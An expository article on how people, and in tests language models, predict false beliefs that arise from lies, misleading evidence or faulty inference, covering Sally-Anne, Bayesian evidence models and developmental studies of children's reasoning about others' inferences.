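# False beliefs that come from lies, misleading evidence and faulty inference

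## How a false belief can arise without a missed observation

People predict what others will do partly by working out what those others believe. Psychologists call this capacity theory of mind, or mindreading. Their best-known test of it is the false-belief task, in which one must predict what a mistaken person thinks or does. A mistaken person makes a better test than a well-informed one because anyone who ignores her beliefs and reports the facts will get the answer wrong. Developmental psychologists wrote the first such tasks for young children, and researchers now also give them to language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting the next word. Here, "the predictor" means whoever does the task, whether a child, an adult or a program.

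In most false-belief tasks, the person is wrong because something changed while she was not looking. Outside the laboratory, people also believe liars, trust friends who have the facts wrong, read too much into a sign, or reason badly from what they know. A predictor who can handle missed events may have no basis for a prediction in these other cases.

### Sally, Anne and the last-seen rule

Wimmer and Perner introduced the task in 1983 as a puppet play. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used it to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. In the best-known version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, the child must say where she will look, and the right answer is the basket. Children typically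 begin to pass at 4 to 4.5 years, according to *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*. Younger children tend to choose the box, where the ball is.

A predictor can answer "the basket" with very little thought about Sally's mind by following the last-seen rule and assuming that she believes whatever was true when she last looked. The rule works because Sally's false belief was true when she left the room and then went out of date. The predictor only needs to remember where the ball used to be and when Sally stopped watching.

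The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in the basket before Anne moves the ball, and the child must say where it will be in the picture. The correct answer is again the old location, even though a photograph has no beliefs.

Participants can sometimes pass a false-belief task by using an even cruder rule. Some researchers skip the question and track where participants look while they wait for a character to act. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated and others cannot?* points out a flaw in the only false-belief condition that had replicated robustly in a well-known task of this type. The place where the character should have expected the object was also the last place it had been before it vanished from the scene, so participants could have looked there by following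 the object and ignoring the character.

### Beliefs that were never true

A belief can also be false from the moment someone forms it. Suppose a boy who wants the last biscuits tells his sister that the tin is empty. She believes him, though the tin has had biscuits in it all week. His statement is testimony, which means anything a person is told, true or false, in speech or in writing. The boy is the informant, and in this case he is lying.

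Informants can mislead without lying. A neighbour who mixes up his days tells a newcomer that the market comes on Tuesday, when it comes on Wednesday. He is honest but unreliable, and the newcomer ends up just as wrong as if the neighbour had lied.

Physical things can mislead people too. A woman looks out of the window after a street-cleaning lorry has wet the road, and she thinks it has rained. The wet road is a misleading clue, which is a sign, label or trace that points to a false conclusion, whether or not anyone meant it to. If someone produces the clue to deceive others, it is planted evidence. For example, a teenager might leave his lamp on and his shoes by the door so that his parents will think he is at home.

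A false belief can also come from faulty inference, in which a person draws a false conclusion on their own, from thin evidence or by bad reasoning. For example, a man tries two of the five keys on a ring. Neither turns, so he decides that the right key is not there, although it is the fourth one. Nobody told him anything or tampered with the ring.

None of these beliefs matches an earlier state of the world. The tin was not empty yesterday either, and the market never came on Tuesdays. The last-seen rule therefore gives no prediction for the newcomer, who has never seen the market, and a wrong one for the sister, who last saw biscuits in the tin.

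Developmental psychologists have long used a task that involves this kind of false belief. A child discovers that an M&M box contains a key and must say what somebody who has never looked inside will expect to find. *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task* (Buttelmann, Over and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which the child doesn't have to speak. Infants watched an assistant take blocks out of three boxes with pictures of blocks on them, then discovered that a fourth, identical box held a spoon. Half of the infants made this discovery while an experimenter was in the room, and the other half while she was outside. Later she reached for the fourth box without success, and the infants could hand her either a block or a spoon.

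Twelve of the 18 infants gave her a block when she had missed the surprise, and 12 of 18 gave her a spoon when she had seen it. She had never seen a block in that box, so the infants could not have relied on her having seen one there. The effect was modest and only just statistically significant (p = .046), and the analysis excluded 21 other infants. When the researchers added the 11 of them who had picked an object for themselves or for a parent, the pattern remained but was no longer significant (p = .092).

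### The last-message rule

A predictor who gives up on the last-seen rule can take another shortcut and assume that the person believes whatever she was last told or last read. This last-message rule gives the right answer for the biscuit tin and the market, and for the M&M box too if the label counts as a message. Applying it requires only a record of what reached the person, so a predictor can give the right answer for a story about a lie without noticing that anybody lied.

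The rule fails when the hearer distrusts the speaker. If the boy has tried the same trick every day this week, his sister will probably open the tin. The rule also fails when sources conflict, because it always favours the later one. Under the rule, a woman who reads a label and then hears a friend contradict it would believe the friend, but she would believe the label if she read it second, even though she has the same information either way. Finally, the rule can't explain a false belief when nobody stated the conclusion, as with the man with the keys.

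*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of an unstated conclusion. A hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and round a building until the far spot comes into view. He finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats Korean food. Participants who watched an animation of this path judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected the Mexican truck in the far spot, although only his detour indicated that belief. No Mexican truck had come to campus that day, and he had neither seen it in the far spot nor been told it would be there.

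### The evidence model

These cases require an evidence model, which represents what the person has to go on, how far she trusts each source and what she would conclude. Its simplest mathematical form is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information. The rule multiplies how likely each possibility seemed beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

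*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) retells a common test story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Researchers have tried many altered versions of the story on language models. Suppose the person who finds the bag can't see inside, and a friend tells her that it holds popcorn. Suppose also that she initially thinks popcorn and chocolate equally likely, and that the label and the friend err independently. She expects the label to be right 95% of the time, whichever of the two is in the bag.

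If she rates the friend 90% reliable, the sum runs as follows. For chocolate, the label must be right and the friend wrong: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.0475. For popcorn, the label must be wrong and the friend right: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0225. Chocolate's share of the total is 0.0475 / 0.07, or about 68%. If she rates the friend 99% reliable, the two products become 0.00475 and 0.02475, and chocolate drops to about 16%. With $r_L$ for her trust in the label and $r_F$ for her trust in the friend, the general formula is

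$$P(\text{chocolate}) = \frac{r_L(1-r_F)}{r_L(1-r_F)+(1-r_L)\,r_F}$$

| Her rating of the friend's reliability | Her probability for chocolate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 16% |

The label and the friend's words are the same in every row. Only her trust in him changes, and she goes from nearly certain of chocolate to fairly confident of popcorn. At 50% trust, his words give her no information, so her belief depends on the label alone. At 10%, she thinks he nearly always says the opposite of the truth, so hearing "popcorn" makes her more confident of chocolate than the label alone did.

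The predictor has to use her ratings. If the friend is a practised liar but she doesn't know it, the predictor must enter her 99% and ignore what he himself knows about the friend.

Both shortcuts are special cases of this calculation. If she trusts the friend completely, the probability of chocolate falls to zero and she believes the last thing she heard. Sally trusts her own eyes completely and has learned nothing since she left, so she believes what she last saw. The shortcuts go wrong when trust is partial or when several pieces of evidence bear on the same point.

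Bayes' rule gives the conclusion a person ought to draw, but people don't always draw it. Suppose the man with the keys was initially 90% sure that the right key was on the ring, and thought each of the five was equally likely to be it. After two keys failed, he should still have been about 84% sure, but he gave up. A predictor who assumed sound reasoning would have expected him to try the third key. To account for bad reasoning, the evidence model has to include how this person actually reasons.

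### Orders of belief

"What does she think is in the bag?" is a first-order question because it concerns one mind. "What does the friend think she thinks is in the bag?" is second-order, and the nesting can continue. The order of a belief is the number of minds nested in the question, not a measure of how hard the reasoning is. For example, whether the sister believes her brother about the biscuits is a first-order question, even though she may decide by considering his motives.

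*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a programming language called memo as a formal model of an adult's theory of mind. In its running example, Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has chosen. The command "thinks" opens a small model of Ali inside the model of Zoe, and further "thinks" commands can be nested inside that one. "Observes" updates a character's beliefs by Bayes' rule. Zoe picks a bar based on her model of Ali, even if the real Ali is elsewhere. Memo rejects a program that sends her to his actual location when she is uncertain of it, a mistake the paper calls clairvoyance. Three-year-olds make the same mistake about Sally.

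Language models seldom have trouble working out which order of belief a question calls for. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) asked models to name the order for questions from two standard test sets. GPT-4o was almost always right, but it still got questions about the beliefs themselves wrong.

### Bayesian theory of mind

The formal literature on the idea that a predictor might compute beliefs in this way begins with a model that leaves out false beliefs. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) inferred people's goals by assuming that people plan sensibly and working backwards from their movements. The agents in their model saw everything, so the agents' beliefs always matched the world. The paper only sketched, as later work, a model in which beliefs depend on what the agent can see. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed that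 model in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), where they inferred an agent's beliefs and desires together.

They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent who acts step by step without seeing the whole state of the world. The 2017 food-truck study develops the same approach. In it the agent perceives whatever lies in his line of sight, combines what he perceives with what he believed before, and plans an efficient route to what he wants given the result. An observer can run these steps forwards, from the agent's view to his belief, or backwards, from his path to the belief that would explain it. Written out for a single step, the calculation is

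$$P(B,D,P,S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1,D)\; P(B_1 \mid P,B_0)\; P(P \mid S)\; P(B_0,D,S)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $D$ the agent's desires, $P$ inside the brackets what he perceives and $S$ the situation; $B_0$ is his belief before looking, $B_1$ his belief after, and $B$ the pair of them. The second factor on the right, the new belief given the percept and the old belief, is the evidence model. Its authors say the formalism can be read either as a theory of other minds or as a simulation run on one's own mind, and the arithmetic does not settle the long-standing dispute between these views.

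Nobody speaks in the food-truck world, so nobody lies, and the agent updates his beliefs rationally. The researchers left five of their 78 scenarios out of the analysis because the movements did not fit a rational agent. The model would need trust ratings like those in the popcorn example to cover the sister and the biscuit tin, and a less than rational update to cover the man with the keys.

### Solvable with a model, unsolvable without one

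Both an evidence model and the last-seen rule give the right answer in the Sally–Anne task, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the predictor used. A false-belief task can show that a predictor has an evidence model only if a predictor without one would fail it. Wagner and colleagues similarly argue that success on a task counts as evidence of theory of mind in general only if the task requires it, and that even then a chance correlation may have helped.

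The answer depends on which rules the predictor may use. The last-message rule fails in the popcorn example, because the messages stay the same while the belief changes. A slightly better rule is "she believes the source she trusts most". It picks the label when she rates the friend 90% reliable and the friend when she rates the friend 99% reliable, so it gives the likelier content both times. This rule fails if a second friend also says popcorn, she rates each friend 90% reliable, and the friends err independently. The label is still the source she trusts most, but her probability for chocolate falls from 68% to 19%. If she knows that the second friend is only repeating the first, it stays at 68%. A predictor that gets both versions right has either taken account of where the messages came from or used a rule made for exactly this case.

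Someone can always propose such a rule afterwards. Buttelmann and colleagues concede that infants in their box experiment might expect people to look for whatever the picture on a box shows. That rule explains only the infants whose experimenter had not seen the box's unexpected contents. Explaining the other infants takes a second rule, that people expect what they have already seen in a box, and explaining the Sally–Anne task takes a third, that people look for an object where they last saw it. The idea that infants attribute beliefs explains all three cases. This argument from economy is stronger for an infant, who has had little time to learn special rules, than for a language model that has trained on a vast amount of text.

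In the 2017 food-truck study, a simple heuristic matched participants' answers about as well as the full model only when the questions asked about beliefs directly. Baker and colleagues designed the heuristic to weigh cues such as whether the student was moving towards a truck, without representing his mental states. In the first experiment, it matched participants' ratings of what the student had believed about the far spot about as well as the full model did, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For ratings of how much he wanted each kind of food, the heuristic's correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.91 for the full model. In the second experiment, participants could not see which food cart stood where and had to infer this from the path of someone who could. The full model's correlation was 0.91 and the heuristic's was 0.61, even though the researchers had fitted 48 separate weights for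 the heuristic.

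## Children predicting another person's wrong inference

To predict that someone will draw a wrong conclusion, a child must first recognise that people draw conclusions. Suppose a girl sees that a bowl holds only walnuts. Out of her sight, someone moves one item from the bowl into a bag, then tells her where it came from. She now knows that the bag holds a walnut, even though she hasn't looked inside. A child who thinks people know only what they have seen will deny that she knows this, and will have trouble predicting what she would conclude if what she was told were false.

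### Knowing without looking

Sodian and Wimmer (1987) asked children whether another person knew what was in a bag. The person knew what a container held and had heard that one of its items had gone into the bag, but she had not seen the item. Younger children tended to say that she did not know, even when they could draw the inference themselves. Keenan and colleagues (1994), in *When Do Children Begin to Understand Logical Inference*, summarise the finding as showing that children are about six before they recognise that people can gain knowledge by inference. Most children begin to pass the Sally–Anne task well before that age.

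Psychologists call this error inference neglect. A common explanation is that the child overextends the rule "seeing is knowing" and assumes that anyone who has not seen a thing is ignorant of it. *Who Peeked?* reports that three- and four-year-olds also accept that people know about hidden objects they were recently told about, so the rule can't be only about eyesight. But the girl hears only a fact that implies the bag holds a walnut, and the child overlooks the inference she would draw from it.

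Vrouxaki, Freeman and colleagues (1999), in *Inference neglect and ignorance denial*, found that the rule could not be the whole explanation. They tested four- and five-year-olds in pairs. Each child had a box, and the items on a table were divided between the boxes. Then both children looked in their own boxes, or one did, or neither did. A child who remembered what had been on the table and looked in her own box could work out what was in her partner's. The researchers asked the children whether they and their partners knew what was in each other's box, and asked them to explain their answers.

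About a quarter of the children showed full competence. Of the others, some overlooked what a person could have inferred, as in the earlier work, and some claimed to know things that they had neither seen nor inferred, an error that a strict "seeing is knowing" rule would have prevented. Yet almost all the children mentioned inference when they explained how someone knew something, as readily for their partners as for themselves. A test of whether they understood the word "know" did not predict their errors. Vrouxaki and colleagues suggest that children already think of other minds as working like their own, but have difficulty using this insight. If so, a child who overlooks an inference may still have the concept of inference.

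A child can also credit someone with knowledge without considering how that person got it. In *Understanding Inference as a Source of Knowledge*, Pillow, Hill and Boyce (2000) had children rate how certain a puppet was of a toy's colour after it had looked at the toy, inferred the colour or guessed. Most eight- and nine-year-olds rated the puppet as more certain after looking or inferring than after guessing, but most four- to six-year-olds did not. An evidence model has to distinguish looking and inferring from guessing.

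Some results suggest that this understanding begins much earlier, in infancy. Scott, Baillargeon and colleagues showed 18-month-olds a scene in which an experimenter shook an object that rattled and asked another person to do the same. That person then chose between two objects. The researchers concluded that the infants understood how inference could lead her to a false belief about which one rattled. The infants did not have to put her belief into words or say whether she knew anything, so the result does not directly conflict with the failures of older children. But it makes it harder to argue that those children fail because they have no grasp of inference at all.

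### From "she doesn't know" to "she's wrong"

Ruffman (1996) extended work on inference neglect, which concerns whether someone knows something, by also asking children what that person would think. In three experiments, a child watched a sweet go into a box, while a doll only received a message about which sweet it was. The child then judged whether the doll knew the sweet's colour and what colour the doll would think it was. The message supported a true belief in some versions and a false one in others.

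Children tended to say that the doll would think the sweet was the wrong colour whenever she had not looked in the box, even when she could work out the right colour from the message. As a result, they found it easier to attribute a false belief to her than a true one.

This is a different mistake from the one three-year-olds make about Sally. A child who made that mistake in Ruffman's task would report the sweet's actual colour, which would also be the right answer for the doll when the message was true. The children in his study had set their own knowledge aside. They were also generally good at keeping track of which colours the doll knew about and what the message had told her, but they went wrong in working out what she would conclude from this.

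Ruffman considered whether deception had made the false-belief version easier, perhaps because children find tricks easy to follow. He tested this by adding a deceptive version of the true-belief task. He maintained that the children were applying a mistaken idea about minds, which Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, summarize as "ignorance means you get it wrong". This idea is mistaken because an ignorant person can also be undecided or guess correctly.

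### Simulation theory and theory-theory

Ruffman wanted to know whether children understand minds by simulating them or by applying a theory. According to theory-theory, people have an implicit set of general rules about how minds work, comparable to their everyday understanding of physical objects. The philosopher Carruthers, who defends this view, says that we understand notions such as belief and desire largely through their place in this theory. According to simulation theory, people make predictions about someone else by using their own minds as a model. They pretend to have the other person's evidence, reason from it as they normally would, and attribute the result to that person.

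In *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, Perner (1994) uses an example to distinguish simulation from the use of a theory. Sven thinks that all Italians like pasta, and he hears that Maria is Italian. A simulator pretends that both premises are true, concludes that Maria likes pasta and attributes this conclusion to Sven. A theorist reasons about Sven instead, applying the rule that anyone who believes both premises will also believe that Maria likes pasta. Perner accepts that simulation is the more plausible method for most real reasoning, because people can rarely state the rules they reason by.

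Both methods give the same answer about Sven, so a correct prediction does not show which one the predictor used, and errors are more informative. If a child simulates the doll, she should do about as well with a true message as with a false one, provided that she has the inputs right and can draw the inference herself. If she fails to set aside her own knowledge, she will attribute it to the doll, so her errors should tend towards crediting the doll with a true belief. Paul Harris, a psychologist who favoured simulation, had proposed default assumptions that also made true beliefs easier to attribute. A child with a faulty theory, however, could attribute a false belief to the doll every time.

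Ruffman's results fitted the faulty theory. He proposed that children try to keep their judgements about the doll consistent, so once they decide that she doesn't know the colour, they give her a false belief to match. The children also assessed their own beliefs quite differently from the doll's, which is hard to explain if both assessments come from the same reasoning.

Simulation theorists usually explain errors by saying that the predictor put the wrong inputs into the simulation. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, argued that this cannot explain why the errors are systematic. As Short and Riggs summarise her view of the children's data, wrong inputs should produce random errors, or at least less one-sided ones. Saxe also applied the argument to adults who fail to foresee other people's errors of reasoning.

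Short and Riggs reply that simulation together with the growth of processing capacity can explain Ruffman's data. Peterson and Riggs had already proposed such a model. It distinguishes reasoning based on the facts as one knows them from reasoning that first alters those facts to produce someone else's view, and a child has to learn to manage both when she simulates. Limited capacity is a plausible reason for young children to fail, but a capacity account also needs to explain why their errors lead away from the truth. An overloaded child might be expected to fall back on what she knows, which would have given the right colour when the message was true.

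Short and Riggs also weaken the case for theory-theory with the more general point that a rule can describe someone's answers perfectly even if she didn't consult it. "Ignorance means you get it wrong" might be a belief children hold about minds, or it might only describe what happens when some other process breaks down.

Perner had his own evidence against simulation, from a story he devised with Deborrah Howes. John tells Mary that he will put some chocolates in one of two places, and then puts them on the top shelf while she is away. After he leaves, a third person moves them to the bottom shelf. John now has a false belief about the chocolates and also wrongly thinks that he knows where they are. In a follow-up, Perner and a colleague asked 30 children, aged 4 years 8 months to 5 years 5 months, three questions, each with two answers to choose from.

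| What the child had to predict | Correct answer | Children who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Where John will say the chocolates are | Top shelf | 70% |
| Whether John will say that he knows where they are | Yes | 33% |
| Whether Mary will say that John knows | Yes | 37% |

Thirteen children answered the question about the place correctly but got the question about John's view of his own knowledge wrong. Only two did the reverse. Perner argues that wrong inputs cannot explain this, because a child who correctly predicts "top shelf" must already have imagined John's situation properly, and the simulated John should then also say that he knows. A child who relied on simulation should also find Mary's view of John harder to predict than John's own view, because it requires simulating John inside a simulation of Mary, but the children found it no harder.

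Perner explains the result by distinguishing what someone thinks from their attitude to it. A predictor can simulate the content of Sven's conclusion by reasoning about Italians and pasta. A predictor who imagines being John may arrive at "the chocolates are on the top shelf", but still needs some theory to tell whether John knows this, believes it or is only pretending.

Perner's distinction implies that simulation should work well for Ruffman's colour question, because the doll's conclusion follows from what she knows about the sweets and what she hears, much as Sven's follows from his premises. The children's failure on this question is therefore harder for simulation theory to explain than their failure with John. Still, it shows at most that young children do not simulate in this task. An adult might predict the doll's conclusion correctly with or without simulating.

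### Perceptual access reasoning

William Fabricius and his colleagues give a rule like the one in Ruffman's study a much larger role. They hold that children begin to reason about beliefs only at around six, and that from about four until then, children pass false-belief tasks by what Fabricius calls perceptual access reasoning. Children first judge whether someone knows about a situation by whether that person sees it. They then expect the person to act correctly if they know and incorrectly if they don't.

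These steps are enough to pass the Sally–Anne task. A child can reason that Sally did not see the ball move, so she does not know where it is and will go to the wrong place. There are only two places, so the wrong one is the basket. The child reaches the right answer without attributing to Sally any belief about the basket.

The account predicts, surprisingly, that some children will fail true-belief controls. In these stories Sally watches Anne move the ball, goes out, and comes back, so she knows where the ball is. But it is out of sight when she returns, and a child who assesses her access afresh will conclude that she doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. Several laboratories have found this error. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) reports that children under four tend to pass true-belief tasks and fail false-belief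 ones. From four until eight or ten they tend to do the reverse, and they pass both only later.

Tests with three hiding places give further evidence for the account. With two wrong places, "she will go to the wrong place" no longer gives a single answer. *Perceptual access reasoning: developmental stage or system 1 heuristic?* reports that four- and five-year-olds who pass with two places often fail with three, by choosing the place that has nothing to do with the story. A child who had attributed a particular belief to Sally would have no reason to choose that place.

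*Seeing and Believing*, a thesis that defends the account, says that children at this stage also do not distinguish knowing from guessing correctly, or lying from being mistaken. Such a child would think that the boy who lies about the biscuit tin and the neighbour who mixes up market day are doing the same thing.

Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues think the true-belief questions confuse children who understand beliefs. When everyone has watched the ball move, it is odd for an adult to ask where Sally thinks it is. People normally ask about someone's belief when she might be wrong, so the child looks for a mistake that isn't there. In support, Schidelko and Rakoczy cite earlier experiments in which children had no difficulty when the task used no words or when the experimenter announced "a baby question".

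Their own experiment tested the two explanations against each other. In it, 165 children aged four to seven watched animations over a video call. A cat sees a flower go into Box 1 and later sees it move to Box 2. Half of the conditions included the features that should trigger perceptual access reasoning: the cat left after the move and came back, nobody reminded the child what the cat had seen, and the question asked where the cat would look first. Independently, half of the conditions added a cow that had missed the move. Because the child also had to say where the cow would look, the question about the cat was no longer pointless.

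The main analysis covered the 117 children who had passed a standard false-belief task. When the story included the triggering features and no cow, they answered 20% of the true-belief questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the other three conditions they did better than chance. Removing the triggers helped, as Fabricius would expect, and so did adding the cow, as Rakoczy would expect.

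The condition with both the triggers and the cow distinguishes between the two accounts. Both animals have been out of sight of the flower, so a child using perceptual access reasoning would predict that both go to the wrong box, and would be wrong about the cat. A child who just reports where the flower is would be wrong about the cow. Neither strategy produces both correct answers, but the children gave both within the same story more often than expected from guessing.

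Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children had produced this result. In his reanalysis, seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.90 in this condition, while four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.55, which did not differ from chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, object that he included children who had failed the standard false-belief task. Among those who had passed it, they say, every age group got at least 75% right. They are right to restrict the comparison, because the dispute is about how children who pass the task do so. But they acknowledge that their analysis of this condition was exploratory, because their preregistration had not made clear that this condition was the decisive one. They also now allow for a milder version of Fabricius's account, in which children understand beliefs but sometimes fall back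 on the shortcut.

Even if Rakoczy and Schidelko are right, children could pass their experiment by following the last-seen rule, which is to assume that people think an object is where they last saw it. The cat last saw the flower in Box 2 and the cow last saw it in Box 1, so the rule gives the right answer for both, and nobody in the story has to infer anything. The result counts against the idea that four-year-olds treat everyone who has lost sight of something as wrong about it, but it does not show that they can work out what a person would conclude from partial evidence.

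### What an error or a correct answer shows

A simplified version of Ruffman's task makes it easier to see which answers would show this. Suppose there are four dishes, one of green sweets, one of red, one of yellow, and one of green and red mixed. The doll has seen all four and trusts the speaker. The child sees that the sweet in the box is green, but the doll hears only which dish it came from.

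| What the doll hears | Child reports the facts | Child assumes that ignorance means error | Child uses an evidence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "From the green dish" (true) | Green | Red or yellow | Green |
| "From the red dish" (false) | Green | Red or yellow | Red |
| "From the mixed dish" (true) | Green | Red or yellow | Undecided between green and red |

The clearest error is "yellow" after the doll has heard "from the red dish". A child who gives this answer has noticed that the doll hasn't looked, but hasn't used what the doll heard. "Red" after "from the green dish" is the same mistake. A child who answers "green" after "from the red dish" has not set her own knowledge aside, so her answer doesn't show what she would predict if she did.

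Even the clearest errors show only that the child did not use an evidence model on that occasion. Vrouxaki and colleagues found that children could mention inference and still misjudge who knew what. Rakoczy's objection may also apply to Ruffman's true-belief questions, because asking children what the doll thinks can suggest to them that she is wrong. Researchers could test this by adding a second doll who hears a false message, as Schidelko and Rakoczy added the cow.

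Correct answers about a false belief don't by themselves show that a child can predict another person's wrong inference. If red and green were the only colours, a child who assumed that ignorant people are always wrong would answer correctly whenever the message was false. To show that she can predict a false conclusion, she must also predict the true one when the doll has the evidence for it.

A child who gets all three rows right could still be following a simple rule, such as "the doll thinks the sweet is like the ones in the dish she heard about". To rule this out, an experimenter would have to keep the message the same and change the doll's other information, as in the popcorn example. If the doll had never seen inside the dishes, she should have no idea of the sweet's colour after hearing "from the red dish", unless she takes the dish's name as a clue.

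## Predicting belief when someone was told one thing and saw another

Suppose Nadia sees that a jar holds sugar, and that evening her flatmate Tom tells her it holds salt. Under the last-seen rule she believes the jar holds sugar, and under the last-message rule she believes it holds salt, so the predictor has to judge whether she will trust what she saw or what Tom said. Some test stories settle this by calling the speaker a trusted friend or by specifying whom the characters believe. Otherwise the predictor needs some idea of how much weight a character gives to each source.

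Nadia's own eyes are a better source than hearsay, but they told her only about the moment when she looked. Someone may have refilled the jar since. Let $c$ be the probability she would have given to such a swap before Tom spoke, and $r$ her rating of Tom's reliability. If sugar and salt are the only possibilities, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{salt}) = \frac{c\,r}{c\,r+(1-c)(1-r)}$$

If she thinks a swap has a 5% chance and rates Tom 90% reliable, she should put the probability of salt at about 32%, and she will probably go on believing the jar holds sugar. If people in her flat often refill jars, so that she gives a swap a 30% chance, the probability of salt rises to 79%.

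### Adults and the truth of the message

Mitchell and colleagues (1996), in *Contamination in Reasoning About False Belief*, tested children aged about five and nine, and adults, using stories and videos in which a character heard a message presented as fact. In some cases the character had already seen something that contradicted the message. Participants judged whether the character would believe the message. Unlike the character, they knew whether it was true.

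In Nadia's case, participants who got the true version would know that someone had replaced the sugar with salt after she looked. Those who got the false version would know that the jar still held sugar. Nadia has the same evidence in both versions.

In three scenarios, adults were more likely to say the character would believe the message when they themselves knew it was true than when they thought it was false. Children often said that the character would disbelieve a message that contradicted what she had seen, whether or not the message was true.

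The adults' shift is an error because a fact that hasn't reached Nadia cannot affect what she concludes. If $E$ stands for everything she has to go on, then

$$P(\text{she believes Tom} \mid E,\ \text{Tom is right}) = P(\text{she believes Tom} \mid E,\ \text{Tom is wrong})$$

The truth of a message can matter if it changes $E$, for instance if Tom stammers when he lies. If the evidence is the same in both versions, an adult may reasonably say that Nadia will believe Tom or that she won't, but the answer should be the same for both. The design is good because it exposes a mistake without anyone having to decide how much she should trust him.

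Each way of making the prediction gives its own pattern of answers.

| How the predictor answers | Message is true | Message is false |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that she knows the facts | Believes it | Disbelieves it |
| Assumes that ignorance means error | Disbelieves it | Believes it |
| Last-seen rule | Disbelieves it | Disbelieves it |
| Last-message rule | Believes it | Believes it |
| Evidence model | Depends on her trust | Same answer as for the true message |

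The adults' answers moved towards the first row, but they may still have considered the character's mind. An adult could build a sensible evidence model of Nadia and still base one of its numbers on his own knowledge. If he knows about the swap, he may put its chance at 30% when she would put it at 5%, and so predict that she will believe Tom. If he knows that nobody touched the jar, he may put the chance at 1%, and her predicted probability for salt falls to 8%. His knowledge could also affect how reliable he thinks Tom seems to her. Raising that rating from 90% to 99%, with the chance of a swap still at 5%, raises the probability for salt to 84%. His answer of "believes" or "disbelieves" doesn't show which number he got wrong.

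The children's answers fit the last-seen rule. In terms of the formula, they answered as if the character thought there was no chance that anything had changed since she looked, so no message could persuade her. They avoided the adults' error, but a predictor who never lets a message override sight will avoid it automatically. Their answers don't fit the "ignorance means you get it wrong" rule that Ruffman's results had suggested, under which the character would accept false messages and reject true ones.

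Children do not always keep their own knowledge out of such judgements. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* describes an experiment by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon in which two-and-a-half-year-olds could say where Emma would look for her apple. When the experimenters told them where the apple now was, the children tended to point there instead.

### Whether the adults' bias is reasonable

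In other experiments, adults made a similar error without any conflicting testimony. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, gave adults a version of the Sally–Anne task with four containers. As *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes, Vicki put her violin in a blue container and left, and someone moved it. One group learned that it was now in the red container, and another learned only that it was in a different container. Both groups then gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Those who knew about the red container gave the blue one a significantly lower probability, although Vicki had the same evidence in both cases. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) cite this work and the study by Mitchell and colleagues among many that found such a bias in adults.

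Birch and Bloom stress that detecting the bias in a task like theirs takes a sensitive measure. Vicki has every reason to look in the blue container and nobody has told her otherwise, so the right answer is obvious. The answer is less obvious in Nadia's case, and when her evidence is nearly balanced, a small distortion in the predictor's estimate of her trust can reverse the prediction.

Wang and Leslie (2016) defend the tendency behind these errors. They recorded where preschoolers and adults looked in anticipation of a character's action and found the same bias even when the task used no words. They argue that the bias is part of mindreading, a rational starting assumption that other people believe what we believe. This assumption is plausible as a general policy because most of people's beliefs about ordinary things are true and widely shared. A predictor who knew nothing about what Nadia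 had seen or heard could reasonably guess that she was right about what the jar contained.

But the participants in Mitchell's experiments knew what the character had seen and heard, so they did not need to use their own beliefs as a substitute for that evidence. The adults' error was to keep giving weight to a reasonable assumption after they had learned enough to replace it.

### Infants and the corrective remark

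A speaker can also correct someone's outdated belief. *Can an agent's false belief be corrected by an appropriate communication?* (Song, Onishi and colleagues, 2008) tested whether 18-month-olds expect this. One person (the searcher) played with a ball and hid it in a box while a helper watched. While the searcher was away, the helper moved the ball to a cup. When the searcher came back, the helper told her either "The ball is in the cup!" or "I like the cup!" The searcher then reached for the box or the cup.

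Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so researchers use looking time to measure expectation. When the helper said "The ball is in the cup!", infants looked longer if the searcher then reached for the box. When the helper said "I like the cup!", they looked longer if she reached for the cup. In a second experiment, the helper only pointed to the ball's new location, and infants again seemed to expect the searcher to go there.

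Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, repeated the design with 60 Korean infants and a subtler control. The helper said "The ball and the cup!" instead of saying that she liked the cup, so she named the object and the place without saying that one was in the other. Each infant saw only one ending, and the average looking times were as follows.

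| What the helper said | Searcher reaches for the box | Searcher reaches for the cup |
|---|---|---|
| "The ball is in the cup!" | 24.9 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| "The ball and the cup!" | 15.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds |

The reversal rules out two simple explanations. Infants who just liked looking at the box would have looked longer at it after both remarks. Hearing the words "ball" and "cup" together can't have produced the result either, because both remarks contain them.

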